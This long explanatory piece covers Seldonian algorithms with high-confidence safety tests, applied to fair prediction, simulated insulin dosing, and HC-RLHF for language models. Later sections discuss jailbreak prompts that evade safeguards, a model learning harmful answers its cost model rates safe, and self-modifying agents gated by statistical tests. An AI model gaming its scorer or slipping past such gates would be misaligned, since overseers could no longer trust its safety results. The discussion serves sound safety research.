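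NDLR never returned a line that broke the limit. QNDLR did in fewer than 5 percent of trials. As expected, both produced lines with a higher mean squared error than least squares.

Even the t-test would not help the employer with 1,000 past applicants, because a line with a sample average of exactly 0 would need about 770 pairs in D2 to pass, or roughly 1,900 applicants in all. With Hoeffding's inequality, increasing the range b from 6 to 24 raises the minimum from 16,600 applicants to about 265,000, so a cautious choice of b could account for most of the 300,000.

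The researchers also ran ordinary regression with a penalty for unfairness, using penalty weights of 2, 4 and 8. This method always returned a line. With small data sets, the line often broke the limit, even when the weight gave an acceptable d on average.

### Results for students

For the real students, Thomas and colleagues used leave-one-out cross-validation. They trained each algorithm on everyone except one student, predicted that student's GPA, and repeated this for all 43,303 students. The discrimination statistics for the resulting predictions were as follows:

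| Method | d |
|---|---|
| Least squares | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Penalty only, weight 0.1 | −0.26 |
| Penalty only, weight 1 | −0.04 |
| QNDLR | 0.03 |
| QNDLR with penalty, weight 0.1 | 0.03 |
| QNDLR with penalty, weight 1 | 0.01 |

The first three methods are standard and have no protection against unfairness. All three overestimated men's GPAs and underestimated women's, and more flexible models did not remove the gap. Because most GPAs are near the top of the scale, Thomas and colleagues consider a difference of 0.27 significant.

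A penalty alone worked with a weight of 1 but did almost nothing with a weight of 0.1. Combining the penalty with QNDLR makes a poor choice of weight less dangerous, because the line must still pass the safety test. The penalty also helps when there is plenty of data. QNDLR alone then tends to choose a line just inside the limit, while the penalty favors lines that reduce unfairness further.

The fairer lines had a slightly higher mean squared error than those from the standard methods. Thomas and colleagues warn that QNDLR did not make better predictions for everyone. The constraint limits only the difference between the groups' average errors. With a penalty weight of 0.1, QNDLR overestimated men's grades by more than 0.025 on average, but the constraint allowed this because the average error for women was close enough to that for men.

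QNDLR returned a solution in all 43,303 runs, but this is little evidence of how often it would do so with new data. Any two of the training sets share all but one student, so the runs are nearly one run repeated 43,303 times. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether the failure rate is below δ. Testing that would require many separate samples of students. The claim of approximately 95 percent confidence rests on the t-test, not on the number of runs.

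### Five definitions of fairness

A second experiment with the same students gives better evidence about failure rates. The algorithms had to predict whether a student's GPA would be at least 3.0, and Thomas and colleagues ran 250 trials for each data size, drawing a new training set each time and checking the result on other students. They did this for five definitions of fairness. Demographic parity compares how often the classifier predicts a high GPA for women and men, and disparate impact limits the ratio of those two rates. Equal opportunity compares false negative rates, predictive equality compares false positive rates, and equalized odds compares both. The Hoeffding and t-test versions of the Seldonian classifier kept the failure rate below 5 percent for every definition and data size. Standard classifiers usually violated the fairness limits. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints,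 two methods designed to produce fair classifiers, each violated at least one limit, and with small training sets they often did so even for definitions they were built to enforce. The Seldonian classifiers were less accurate in some cases and often returned "No Solution Found" when data were scarce, but with enough data they consistently returned solutions about as accurate as those of the best alternatives. The tolerances were fairly loose, at 0.15 for demographic parity and 0.35 for equalized odds, and stricter ones would have required more data.

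## Insulin doses: what returning no solution means

Thomas and colleagues add "No Solution Found" (NSF) to Θ, the set of solutions that the algorithm may return, and define every constraint function so that g(NSF) ≤ 0. Returning NSF therefore never counts as a failure.

Without the option to return NSF, some problems might have no Seldonian algorithm. Suppose an employer has records on only ten applicants and wants 95 percent confidence that a line is fair. An algorithm that always had to return a line would break the constraint too often in some populations, because ten records can't reliably separate fair lines from unfair ones. When NSF is allowed, an algorithm can satisfy any set of constraints by ignoring the data and always returning NSF. Thomas and colleagues call this algorithm "trivially Seldonian".

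The constraints can't rule out a useless algorithm that always returns NSF, so the objective f has to give it a low score. The designer must then decide how to score NSF, since there is no mean squared error to compute when no line is returned. When Thomas and colleagues averaged the results of their diabetes experiments, they gave NSF the same score as the treatment the patient was already using, so an algorithm that always returns NSF would show no improvement.

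### When an algorithm may decline

NSF is most useful when it is acceptable to keep things as they are. Usually a solution is already in use, and this baseline stays in place if the algorithm returns NSF. The baseline can be something the algorithm couldn't have produced, such as a physician's own judgment.

If the algorithm returns No Solution Found (NSF), it does so at the end of training, before anyone uses a new dosing rule. A person with diabetes who is about to eat has to inject some amount of insulin, and the old dosing rule still determines how much.

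Some decisions have no acceptable baseline. For example, a hospital might have to ration a scarce drug for a new disease with no existing rule to fall back on, and giving the drug to nobody would harm patients. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation may not be viable when an application requires some decision other than "No Solution Found" (NSF). If the hospital's staff improvise a rule after the algorithm returns NSF, the guarantee doesn't cover that rule.

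Even when there is a baseline, it may not satisfy the constraint. In the diabetes case, the constraint compares a new policy with the current one, so the current one satisfies it automatically. The employer's limit on unfairness, however, is absolute. If the employer has been using the least squares line, with a d of −0.67, NSF leaves that line in use, and applicants still face the same discrimination even though the algorithm has met its guarantee.

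NSF is also all or nothing, and Prinster and colleagues offer a more gradual alternative. They start with a baseline policy known to be safe and limit how much more often the new policy may take any given action than the baseline does. Loosening the limit moves the policy from the baseline toward the new proposal. Their method uses data from the baseline to find how loose the limit can be while keeping the expected harm within the user's tolerance. The user can then get part of an improvement when the data don't support all of it. But the method needs a safe baseline, which the hospital and the employer both lack.

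### The dosing problem

People with type 1 diabetes don't produce enough insulin, the hormone that moves sugar out of the blood, so many inject it before meals. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which damages health over the years. Too much can cause hypoglycemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma and death. Thomas and colleagues used a simple formula for the dose:

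dose = (blood sugar − target) ÷ CF + carbohydrates in the meal ÷ CR

The target blood sugar is 108 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL). The correction factor (CF) is how much one unit of insulin is assumed to lower blood sugar. The carbohydrate ratio (CR) is how many grams of carbohydrate one unit is assumed to cover.

Suppose a person has a blood sugar of 158 and is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate. With CR = 10 and CF = 12.5, the dose is 4 + 6 = 10 units. With CR = 8.5 and CF = 10, it is about 12.1 units. For the simulated patient in the main experiment, the first pair of settings was close to the best possible, while the second often caused hypoglycemia. The right settings differ from person to person, and results vary so much from day to day that a few days of records can't show which pair is better.

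The patient was "adult#003" in T1DMS, a simulator of human metabolism that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical tests of diabetes treatments. The patient ate three meals a day, with random sizes and times. The researchers assumed that a physician had proposed ranges of 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF, and that the current policy was to draw a new random pair from the full ranges each day. The daily variation is essential because records from a patient who always used the same pair would contain no information about other pairs.

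The objective penalized the squared distance between blood sugar and the target of 108 mg/dL at every minute, with twice the weight when blood sugar was below the target. The constraint counted only the minutes below 108, where a blood sugar of x had a penalty of (x − 108)² ÷ 1,623, and averaged the penalties over the day. A reading of 100 adds about 0.04 and a reading of 60 adds about 1.42, 36 times as much. The constraint function g was the new policy's expected penalty minus the current policy's, so it was positive if the new policy made low blood sugar more common. δ was 5 percent.

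### Testing 27 candidates on all the data

The algorithms for job applicants and students each chose one candidate with part of the data and tested it on the rest. The diabetes algorithm instead used all the data to test a short list of candidates fixed in advance. Each of the 27 candidates was a pair of smaller CR and CF ranges covering a quarter of the original area. A candidate of this size could restrict CR to between 9.75 and 11 and CF to between 12.5 and 15.

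The algorithm works as follows:

1. Calculate a lower bound on the current policy's average penalty for low blood sugar.
2. For each candidate, use importance sampling to calculate an upper bound on its average penalty.
3. Keep the candidates whose upper bound is no higher than the current policy's lower bound.
4. Return the remaining candidate with the best estimated objective, or NSF if none remains.

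Importance sampling is simple here because the patient picks settings uniformly at random. In the basic version, each candidate's estimate is the average over the days when the patient's settings fell inside that candidate's ranges, which is about a quarter of all days.

The 27 candidates and the current policy need 28 bounds, so each bound gets a failure probability of δ/28, or about 0.18 percent. By the union bound, all 28 then hold at the same time with 95 percent probability. This lets the algorithm use the same data to choose among the candidates that pass. The bounds come from Student's t-test, so the algorithm is quasi-Seldonian.

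Dividing δ makes the bounds stricter, so with large samples they need about 2.2 times as many days as a comparison between the current policy and a single candidate. However, the algorithm doesn't have to set aside any data for a search. Thomas and colleagues recommend this design mainly for users who have a few ideas about how to improve the current policy, because the candidates have to be listed, and nobody could list every possible neural network, for instance.

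The main experiment also used a model of a slightly different patient to reduce the noise in the estimates. The model predicted some of the day-to-day variation, which the algorithm could then subtract. It would have been a poor guide by itself, since the settings that worked best for it often caused hypoglycemia in adult#003.

### How often each method returned a harmful policy

Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials for each amount of data, from five days to a year. For comparison, they ran a standard algorithm that chose the candidate with the best estimated objective and had no safety test.

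The quasi-Seldonian algorithm returned new policies with as little as one month of data. With five months (roughly 180 days, according to the supplement), it always returned one. In the 2017 preprint, Thomas and colleagues gave a range of three to six months. None of the policies returned in the later experiment increased the prevalence of low blood sugar. With no failures in 200 trials, the true failure rate for a given amount of data could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, which is well below the permitted 5 percent. Without the second patient model, the algorithm returned some harmful policies, also at a rate well below 5 percent.

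The standard algorithm always returned a new policy. With little data, that policy often made low blood sugar more common, even though the objective already penalized it. The rate of harmful policies took roughly 75 days of data to fall to about 5 percent. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm began returning policies frequently with about the same amount of data, so in this case the safety test added little delay beyond the period when the standard algorithm was unsafe.

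The researchers repeated the experiment with all ten of the simulator's adults and with other constraints, using 32 trials for each combination. Failure rates again stayed well below 5 percent. One of these constraints, which limited the time spent at or below 70 mg/dL, required more data than the original. Adult#003 spent only about 1 percent of the time that low under the current policy, so most minutes in the records carried no information about the constraint.

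These guarantees are for an individual patient, because the algorithm tests each patient's new policy on that patient's own records. A treatment that does better on average in a trial could still leave some patients worse off. The physician's ranges didn't make the algorithm safe, since they included settings that often caused hypoglycemia and the standard algorithm used the same ranges. These results come from simulations, though, and the paper says that nobody should use the algorithm as it stands to treat patients. Its dosing formula ignores exercise and any insulin still active from earlier injections.

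### A constraint that ruled out every improvement

In the main experiment, both algorithms increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar, at or above 180 mg/dL. The user hadn't required them to avoid this. Thomas and colleagues therefore ran a variant with the same objective, but required that the new policy not increase the time with high blood sugar. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm returned NSF in every trial, even with a year of data.

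The researchers checked all 27 candidates and found that each would either break the constraint or lower the objective. Because the objective penalizes low blood sugar more heavily than high blood sugar, the candidates that improved the objective also made high blood sugar more common. They call No Solution Found (NSF) the ideal result here.

The published pseudocode doesn't fully explain why the algorithm returned no solution. The algorithm returns the best candidate that passes the safety test without checking that this candidate is better than the current policy, so it could have returned one that satisfied the constraint but lowered the objective. Perhaps the differences in high blood sugar were too small for a year of records to show that any candidate was safe.

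### Why there was no solution

An algorithm can return NSF for several reasons, and each calls for a different response:

| Cause | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | With 400 pairs of applicants in the safety data, no line can pass | More data |
| Conflicting constraints | The employer wants both the average predictions and the average errors of the two groups to be nearly equal | Dropping or loosening a constraint |
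| A poor candidate | Candidate selection picks the least squares line for the students, although fairer lines exist | A better search |

A good candidate can also fail because of an unlucky sample, and the output is NSF in all these cases. A physician who sees it might spend another year collecting data for a constraint that no candidate can meet. Thomas and colleagues list as an open question how an algorithm could indicate whether the constraints conflict or the data are insufficient. In the high blood sugar experiment, they could investigate the cause only because they could simulate every candidate, which a physician can't do with a real patient.

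A bound in the other direction would provide part of the answer. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that repeatedly samples a language model's answers to a prompt and estimates how often they violate a requirement. The test ends with "Feasible" if an upper bound on the violation rate is within the user's limit, and with "Infeasible" if a lower bound is above it. Otherwise, it keeps sampling.

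A safety test could make the same distinction. Suppose the employer's limit on d is 0.1. If the data place a line's d between 0.02 and 0.18, more data might still show that the line is fair. If they place it between 0.12 and 0.20, the line is almost certainly unfair, and more data won't change that. With a short list like the 27 dosing policies, an algorithm could check every candidate this way and report if none can satisfy the constraint. In a search over all possible lines, finding that one candidate is unfair is only weak evidence that the rest are.

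### Returned solutions can be unsafe more often than δ

As in the advertising case, δ limits how often the algorithm returns an unsafe solution among all its runs, including those that end in NSF. The unsafe share of the solutions it returns can be much higher. Suppose half of the candidates are unsafe, and that unsafe candidates pass the safety test 5 percent of the time and safe ones 10 percent. In 1,000 runs, the results would be as follows on average:

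| Candidate | Runs | Chance of passing | Solutions returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 500 | 5% | 25 |
| Safe | 500 | 10% | 50 |

The algorithm returns an unsafe solution in 2.5 percent of its runs, well within the guarantee, but a third of the 75 solutions it returns are unsafe.

The problem is the low pass rate for safe candidates. If they passed 80 percent of the time, the algorithm would return 400 safe solutions and 25 unsafe ones, so about 6 percent of the returned solutions would be unsafe. In general, the unsafe share of returned solutions is at most δ divided by the probability that the algorithm returns a solution. With δ = 0.05, this limit is 6.25 percent for an algorithm that returns a solution in 80 percent of its runs, and 67 percent for the algorithm in the example above, which returns one in only 7.5 percent of its runs.

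Returned solutions therefore deserve the most suspicion when the algorithm often returns NSF, as it usually does with little data. With one month of records, the guarantee alone gives a patient little assurance that a returned dosing policy is safe. The main experiment provides better evidence, since none of the policies returned in it was harmful.

### Trying again after NSF

A user who gets NSF will want to collect more data and run the algorithm again. As with repeated rounds of the advertising algorithm, the risks can add up, and Thomas and colleagues give the limit on the total risk over k runs as min{1, kδ}. The actual risk may be lower, but if a patient tests 20 unsafe candidates, each on fresh data with δ at 5 percent, the chance that at least one passes can still be about 64 percent, as with the employer's 20 unfair lines.

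If the patient keeps testing the same candidate on a growing set of records, the tests share data and the risk grows more slowly, but it still rises above 5 percent. The sample average fluctuates as data arrive, so each new test is another chance for an unsafe candidate to pass. If testing continues indefinitely, the chance that a candidate barely over the limit eventually passes approaches 100 percent.

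The mistake of ignoring this also occurs outside machine learning. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes it in methods that use samples to check the behavior of systems with random outcomes. The flawed proofs rely on each estimate being correct with the stated probability. But the methods use the estimates to decide when to stop, which can bias the final result.

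One remedy is to divide δ among the tests in advance. Someone who plans 12 monthly tests and wants a total risk of 5 percent can run each at about 0.42 percent. With large samples, each test then needs about 2.6 times as much data as a single test at 5 percent. A user with no fixed end date could assign half of the remaining δ to each test, but the tenth test would get only about 0.005 percent.

### Bounds that remain valid at every look

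Thomas and colleagues suggest a stronger guarantee, under which the chance of ever deploying an unsafe solution is at most δ, however many times the algorithm runs. They propose building such an algorithm with confidence sequences. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval contains the true value with 95 percent probability at one sample size chosen in advance. A 95 percent confidence sequence gives an interval after every observation, and with 95 percent probability all the intervals contain the true value. The user can then check the result at any time and stop when it is good enough.

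One way to construct these sequences is to imagine a gambler who bets against a claim. Suppose the claim is that a rule misreads at least 5 percent of tumor scans. The gambler starts with $1. Each correct reading multiplies the money by 1.04, and each misreading multiplies it by 0.24. If the true error rate is exactly 5 percent, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.04 + 0.05 × 0.24 = 1, so the gambler breaks even on average, and if the rate is higher, the gambler loses.

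When the claim is true, the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is therefore at most 5 percent. If it were higher, a gambler who planned to stop at $20 would have more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a game with no average gain. A user can check the total after every scan and accept the rule as soon as the total reaches $20. A rule that makes no mistakes reaches $20 after 77 scans, and each misreading cancels about 36 correct ones. A test with a single sample size fixed in advance could accept a rule with a perfect record after 59 scans, so being able to check at any time requires 18 more scans in this case.

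Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, used this betting method to compare a new policy with the one in use, a procedure they call gated deployment. The current policy stays in use while the user collects data from it. Importance sampling uses these data to estimate the new policy's average reward minus the current one's, and a confidence sequence gives an interval for this difference. The user switches to the new policy once the whole interval is above zero, discards it if the whole interval falls below zero, and otherwise keeps collecting data. The user can therefore tell whether a policy has failed or just needs more data.

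One test of the procedure used images of handwritten digits, where a policy earns a reward for naming the right digit. The new policy's average reward was about 0.17 higher than the old policy's. With a 1 percent error limit, the procedure detected this improvement after 657 images. An ordinary trial of both policies, also with a confidence sequence, needed only 440 images but had to use the new policy for half of them. If the new policy had been worse, the trial would have exposed users to it, whereas gated deployment would have kept the old policy running.

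Gated deployment provides much of what Thomas and colleagues proposed, but only for a single new policy that doesn't depend on the data used to test it. It also covers only one-off decisions, such as naming a digit, not long sequences of dependent ones. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) develops confidence sequences for one-off decisions when the data come from a process that adapts over time. A full sequential algorithm would also have to keep proposing new candidates. The supplement to the *Science* article raises the question of how such an algorithm should reuse the candidate data and safety data, since earlier test results may influence the next candidate.

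Recent work on AI agents that modify themselves faces the same problem. Such an agent repeatedly proposes changes to its own instructions or tools, and a statistical test, or gate, decides whether to accept each one. In *SGM*, Wu and colleagues (2025) proposed a single error budget for the whole series of changes. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) combined such a budget with confidence sequences and took the "no solution found" output from Thomas and colleagues. Sengupta left this gate out of the live software engineering tests because it took too long to run. The improvements in those tests, such as a rise from 29 to 34 solved problems out of 52, are therefore not evidence that the gate works. Sengupta also leaves open whether the classical guarantees hold when an agent generates its own data.

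As the agent uses up a fixed budget, the gate becomes stricter, and eventually even good changes may fail. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, instead limit the expected share of accepted changes that make the agent unacceptably worse. Their method, TRUST, uses the gambler's test and can loosen its threshold as it accepts more changes. They tested it with two language models on two sets of reading questions and one set of programming problems. When a simple gate accepted any change that raised the test score, about 46 percent of the accepted changes made the agent worse, compared with about 3 percent for TRUST.

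This guarantee is weaker than a limit on the chance of ever accepting a bad change. If the permitted share is 5 percent and the agent accepts 100 changes, about five can be bad. That may be tolerable for an agent that answers reading questions, but less so for one that sets a patient's insulin doses.

TRUST also doesn't remove the problem of unsafe solutions among the few that pass. Gao and colleagues count the share of accepted changes that are bad as zero whenever the agent accepts nothing, so with only one proposed change, their guarantee is the same as a Seldonian one. The chance of accepting a bad change is at most 5 percent, but an accepted change may be much more likely than that to be bad.

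TRUST can reuse test problems from round to round because it requires stronger evidence when a problem has already appeared. The user chooses the size of this correction but can't directly observe the bias that reuse creates. The guarantee holds only if the correction is at least as large as that bias.

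## Language models: a safety test after training on human feedback

The lines and dosing rules in the earlier cases had only a few adjustable numbers. A language model has billions, but the same design can be used because a safety test needs only the model's outputs. Yaswanth Chittepu, Blossom Metevier, Philip Thomas and colleagues present a version called HC-RLHF in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They train a language model to give helpful answers, then use prompts held back from training to test whether its answers are harmless enough on average.

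### Separate scores for help and harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with a model that can already follow instructions. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to score answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so its answers score higher. A penalty keeps the language model close to the starting model, because optimizing for the score alone tends to make the answers worse.

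The reward model learns from differences between scores. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the estimated probability that people prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). If the first answer scores 2 points higher, that probability is 88 percent.

A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict when someone asks for help with a crime. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, therefore asks people separately which answer in each pair is more helpful and which is more harmful. The helpfulness labels are used to train the reward model, and the harmfulness labels are used to train a cost model that gives harmful answers higher scores. Safe RLHF then maximizes the average reward while trying to keep the average cost at or below 0. HC-RLHF adds a limit on the chance that the average cost exceeds 0.

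### From prompts to a tested model

The parts of the framework correspond to HC-RLHF as follows:

| Framework | HC-RLHF |
|---|---|
| Data set D | Prompts |
| Solution θ | The language model's weights |
| Objective | Average reward, minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model |
| Constraint function g(θ) | Average cost of the model's answers, minus τ |
| Baseline | For example, the model before this training |

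The user sets τ (tau), the highest acceptable average cost. The average covers all the prompts that might arrive and the random variation in the model's answers. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the prompts into D1 and D2.
2. Train the model on D1 to earn the highest reward for which (average cost) + K(δ) × (standard deviation of cost) is at most τ.
3. Let the trained model answer each prompt in D2, score each answer with the cost model and subtract τ.
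4. Return the model if the Student's t upper bound on the average of these numbers is at most 0, and NSF otherwise.

The published pseudocode leaves out the subtraction in step 3. This makes no difference when τ is 0, but with τ = −9 the printed test could pass a model with an average cost of −1. The pseudocode also describes D2 as pairs of prompts and answers, but the test measures g only if those answers come from the newly trained model.

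### A wide margin during training

K(δ) makes the constraint stricter in training than in the test, for the same reason that the algorithm for student grades doubled its allowance. The formula is

K(δ) = 4t/√B + 2t′/√n,

where B is the number of answers in each training step, n is the number of prompts in D2, and t and t′ are the matching values from the t-test's table. The researchers chose the factors 4 and 2 because they balanced safety and helpfulness well in practice. The second term is the doubled allowance from before. The first is new, and allows for the small samples that each training step uses to estimate cost.

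In the experiments, n was 4,000 and δ was 10 percent. If B counts the 128 answers that four processors handled together, K is about 0.5. Training then has to keep the average cost half a standard deviation below τ, about 24 times the margin the test requires. Nearly all of the training margin comes from the first term.

The algorithm enforces the constraint with a penalty weight λ, which rises while the model violates the constraint and falls while the model satisfies it. Because the constraint includes the standard deviation of the cost, the penalty also depends on how an answer's cost compares with the average. With K at 0.5, an extra point of cost counts 1.5 times as much for an answer one standard deviation above the average as for an answer of average cost, and half as much for an answer one standard deviation below. The algorithm therefore penalizes the model's most harmful answers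 more heavily than Safe RLHF does.

### The theorem

The theorem states that Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ if the cost estimates from D2 are independent and normally distributed. The proof uses the same reasoning as the proof for job applicants. The guarantee covers only what the algorithm returns, so the conclusion near the end that the candidate itself is safe with probability 1 − δ is too strong.

HC-RLHF is quasi-Seldonian because costs aren't exactly normally distributed. With 4,000 prompts, the average cost should be close to normal unless a few answers have very large costs. The version that uses Hoeffding's inequality needs known limits on the cost. A user could safely impose a lower limit by raising very low costs to it, but capping high costs could hide harm.

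The safety prompts must also stay out of the cost model's training data. Otherwise, the cost model may score answers to those prompts differently from answers to new ones.

### Results

The researchers trained three small open models with roughly 1.5 to 3 billion weights: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. The human comparisons came from BeaverTails, a public data set with separate labels for helpfulness and harmfulness.

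To measure how often HC-RLHF returns an unsafe model, the researchers ran it 30 times with the smallest model and τ = 0. Each run used 1,000 training prompts drawn from the same collection. They checked the resulting models on a large separate set of prompts. No run returned an unsafe model or NSF.

An algorithm with a 10 percent failure rate would have about a 4 percent chance of completing 30 independent trials without a failure, so the result is reasonable evidence that the failure rate is below δ. It is weaker evidence that the safety test works, because every candidate was safe and the same 30 models would have been returned without the test. The candidates were probably all safe because of the wide margin used in training. The experiment did not include Safe RLHF, so there is no failure rate for it to compare.

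Safe RLHF did take part in a second experiment, with Llama3.2-3B, 72,000 training prompts and one run for each threshold:

| τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF meets the limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| HC-RLHF meets the limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The researchers acknowledge that one run per threshold can't establish a failure rate, but they argue that a user of Safe RLHF can't reliably predict which thresholds it will meet.

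HC-RLHF showed no cost in helpfulness. When both methods gave answers that the cost model rated safe, the HC-RLHF answer had the higher reward 70 percent of the time for Llama3.2-3B and 92 percent for Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, compare the Llama models' answers to 100 new prompts:

| Criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
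| Harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |

With 100 prompts, HC-RLHF's lead in harmlessness is barely distinguishable from chance. Its lead in helpfulness is clearer but harder to explain, because a stricter constraint permits fewer models and so can't raise the best achievable reward. This lead must come from something else, such as a training run that got closer to the best permitted model, so the results don't show that the safety constraint can be added without reducing helpfulness.

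### An average can hide harmful answers

The test certifies the average cost, so very harmless answers can offset harmful ones. If 90 answers have a cost of −5 and ten have a cost of 40, the average is −0.5, which meets a limit of 0 even though a tenth of the answers are harmful.

The meaning of a score of 0 is also uncertain. The cost model learns only from differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would fit the human comparisons equally well, but it could make a language model that passes the safety test fail. Safe RLHF uses extra training terms that push the scores of harmful answers above 0 and those of harmless answers below it, but HC-RLHF leaves these terms out.

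A follow-up paper, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), shows how weak a limit of 0 can be. It reports that Qwen2.5-3B, before any safety training, had an average cost of about 0 under a cost model trained in the same way. The model was therefore roughly at the limit, although the cost model rated only 55 percent of its answers safe. HC-RLHF's models did far better than their limit required, with 97 to 99 percent of answers rated safe, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The 55 percent figure also means that a user who returns to the starting model after NSF may be using one that often gives harmful answers.

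The framework would allow a different g, such as the share of answers with a cost above 0, minus 1 percent. With 4,000 safety prompts and δ at 10 percent, the t-test would pass a model with up to 32 such answers. That many prompts would still be too few to confirm very small limits. Even if none of the 4,000 answers were harmful, the user could conclude with 90 percent confidence only that the true rate was below about 0.0575 percent.

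*C-SafeGen* (2026) gives a high-probability upper bound on the risk of a language model with a safety filter. One of its two methods for computing the bound uses the binomial distribution and, unlike the t-test, remains valid when harmful answers are rare. It can also test several filter settings at once, correct for the number of tests, and return the settings that meet a risk limit. If none qualifies, it returns an empty list, which serves the same purpose as NSF.

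Chittepu and colleagues changed the training objective. Their method, RAD, compares the whole distribution of costs with that of the starting model. Ideally, the new model would be better at every level, with its worst 1 percent of answers less harmful than the old worst 1 percent, and so on. The requirement used in training is looser. It adds up the improvements across all levels and requires the total to reach 10, but doesn't subtract for levels that get worse. A model could meet this requirement if 60 percent of its answers improved by 20 points, even if its worst 1 percent became far more harmful. The researchers say that such reversals typically shrink toward zero as training proceeds. Some versions of RAD also give extra weight to the worst answers.

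Five of the seven versions of RAD produced a higher share of safe answers than Safe RLHF's 93 percent, and the best reached 97 percent. RAD addresses a weakness of relying on the average, but a user who wants a Seldonian guarantee would still need to test the trained model on fresh prompts.

### The scorer can be wrong

HC-RLHF uses the same cost model to train the language model and to test it. Testing on new prompts protects against a language model that has learned to appear safe only on particular prompts, but not against one that has learned to give harmful answers that the cost model rates as safe.

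Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are harmful and the cost model detects 90 of them. If training removes only those 90, ten harmful answers remain and the cost model detects none of them. The test would then measure a harm rate of zero when the true rate is about 1 percent. Training could also increase the number of undetected harmful answers, since nothing penalizes them. The HC-RLHF paper describes this problem for rewards, where scores can keep rising as the answers get worse.

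A separate scorer would help, either people who label the answers to the safety prompts or a model that played no part in training. GPT-4o-mini's comparison provides some evidence of this kind, but it shows only which of two models is less harmful, not whether either meets a limit.

Two related methods address other parts of the problem. *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) combines a safety test with learning from human preferences to guarantee a policy's performance without direct access to the true reward. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) accounts for sampling error in scores learned from a limited number of comparisons, but not, for example, for mistaken labels from people who can't recognize dangerous medical advice. Its theory also assumes that the compared answers came from a known reference model.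 The paper acknowledges that its experiment, on about 74,000 training examples from a public safety data set, doesn't meet this assumption.

Some tasks have a more concrete measure of harm, such as the share of false claims in an answer. A false claim is easier to define than a harmful answer, although someone still has to check whether a claim is true. Prinster and colleagues tested their approach on medical questions by limiting the expected share of false claims, and it kept more of the true claims than existing methods did.

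### Prompts of another kind

The HC-RLHF researchers state that their guarantee assumes prompts have the same distribution in training and in use. They warn that harmful prompts that were rare in training may become common, and that users may reword requests to evade detection. They leave handling such changes to future work.

The result of a safety test can depend on whether it includes jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. In one experiment in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the penalty weight for harm could vary between 3 and 10, and many answers to jailbreak prompts were still unsafe by the paper's own cost score. With a fixed weight of 30, all answers to both ordinary and jailbreak prompts scored as safe, but many became much less helpful. A test using only ordinary prompts would not have shown how the two models differed on jailbreaks.

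A developer could add a second constraint with its own sample of jailbreak prompts. But the guarantee would cover only jailbreaks like those in the sample, and people who attack a deployed model look for new ones.

Chittepu and colleagues tested RAD on HarmBench, adversarial prompts that they hadn't used for training. GPT-4o-mini compared answers from Safe RLHF with answers from one of the RAD versions that emphasize the worst answers. It rated the RAD version's answers less harmful on 28 percent of prompts and more harmful on 20 percent, with ties on the rest. This suggests that the improvement carries over to unfamiliar prompts, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on how often either model gives harmful answers.

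### Agents that test their own changes

The agents that modify themselves, described in the insulin section, apply the test many times, with the agent's current version as the baseline.

In *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), the changes are lessons that an agent might store in memory after a task. The agent temporarily applies a lesson to a set of tasks, including some meant to prove it wrong. It estimates how much the lesson helps, how often it fails and how much it damages existing abilities. If these estimates meet the limits, the agent stores the lesson. Otherwise, it keeps its old memory. If a lesson helps but fails in some situations, the agent can narrow the conditions for using it and test again. The method relies on a union bound over the lessons and measurements, and each narrowed lesson has to count as another attempt.

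Experiments by Gao and colleagues show that a strict test can keep an agent from improving. They compared TRUST with two strict tests from Wu and colleagues that limit the chance of ever accepting a bad change. Each agent had 30 rounds to improve itself, with 200 examples for testing. Across six combinations of model and task, with five runs of each, one of the strict tests never accepted a change and the other accepted three in total, so both kept the agents safe mostly by leaving them unchanged.

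TRUST accepted only 11 to 21 percent of the changes that would have helped, but its agents gained 24.8 percentage points on average. Agents using a rule that accepted any apparent improvement gained only 23.6, because bad changes undid some of their early progress. TRUST's guarantee in these experiments was loose. It allowed an expected 30 percent of accepted changes to be unacceptable, and a change counted as unacceptable only if it lowered the agent's true score by at least 10 percentage points. The agents did much better than the guarantee required, so the results are better evidence of TRUST's usual behavior than of the strength of its guarantee.

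Sengupta acknowledges that a cautious test may return NSF indefinitely. In Sengupta's design for programming agents, the system can reject a change to an agent, such as new instructions, and still keep good work the changed agent produced, such as a software fix.

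## Text messages and teamwork: designs that change the split or the single test

The usual Seldonian design splits the data and tests a single candidate, and both choices have drawbacks. If half of the records go to the search and half to the safety test, sampling error in each step is about 1.4 times what it would be with all the records. If the one candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" (NSF) even when the runner-up would have passed.

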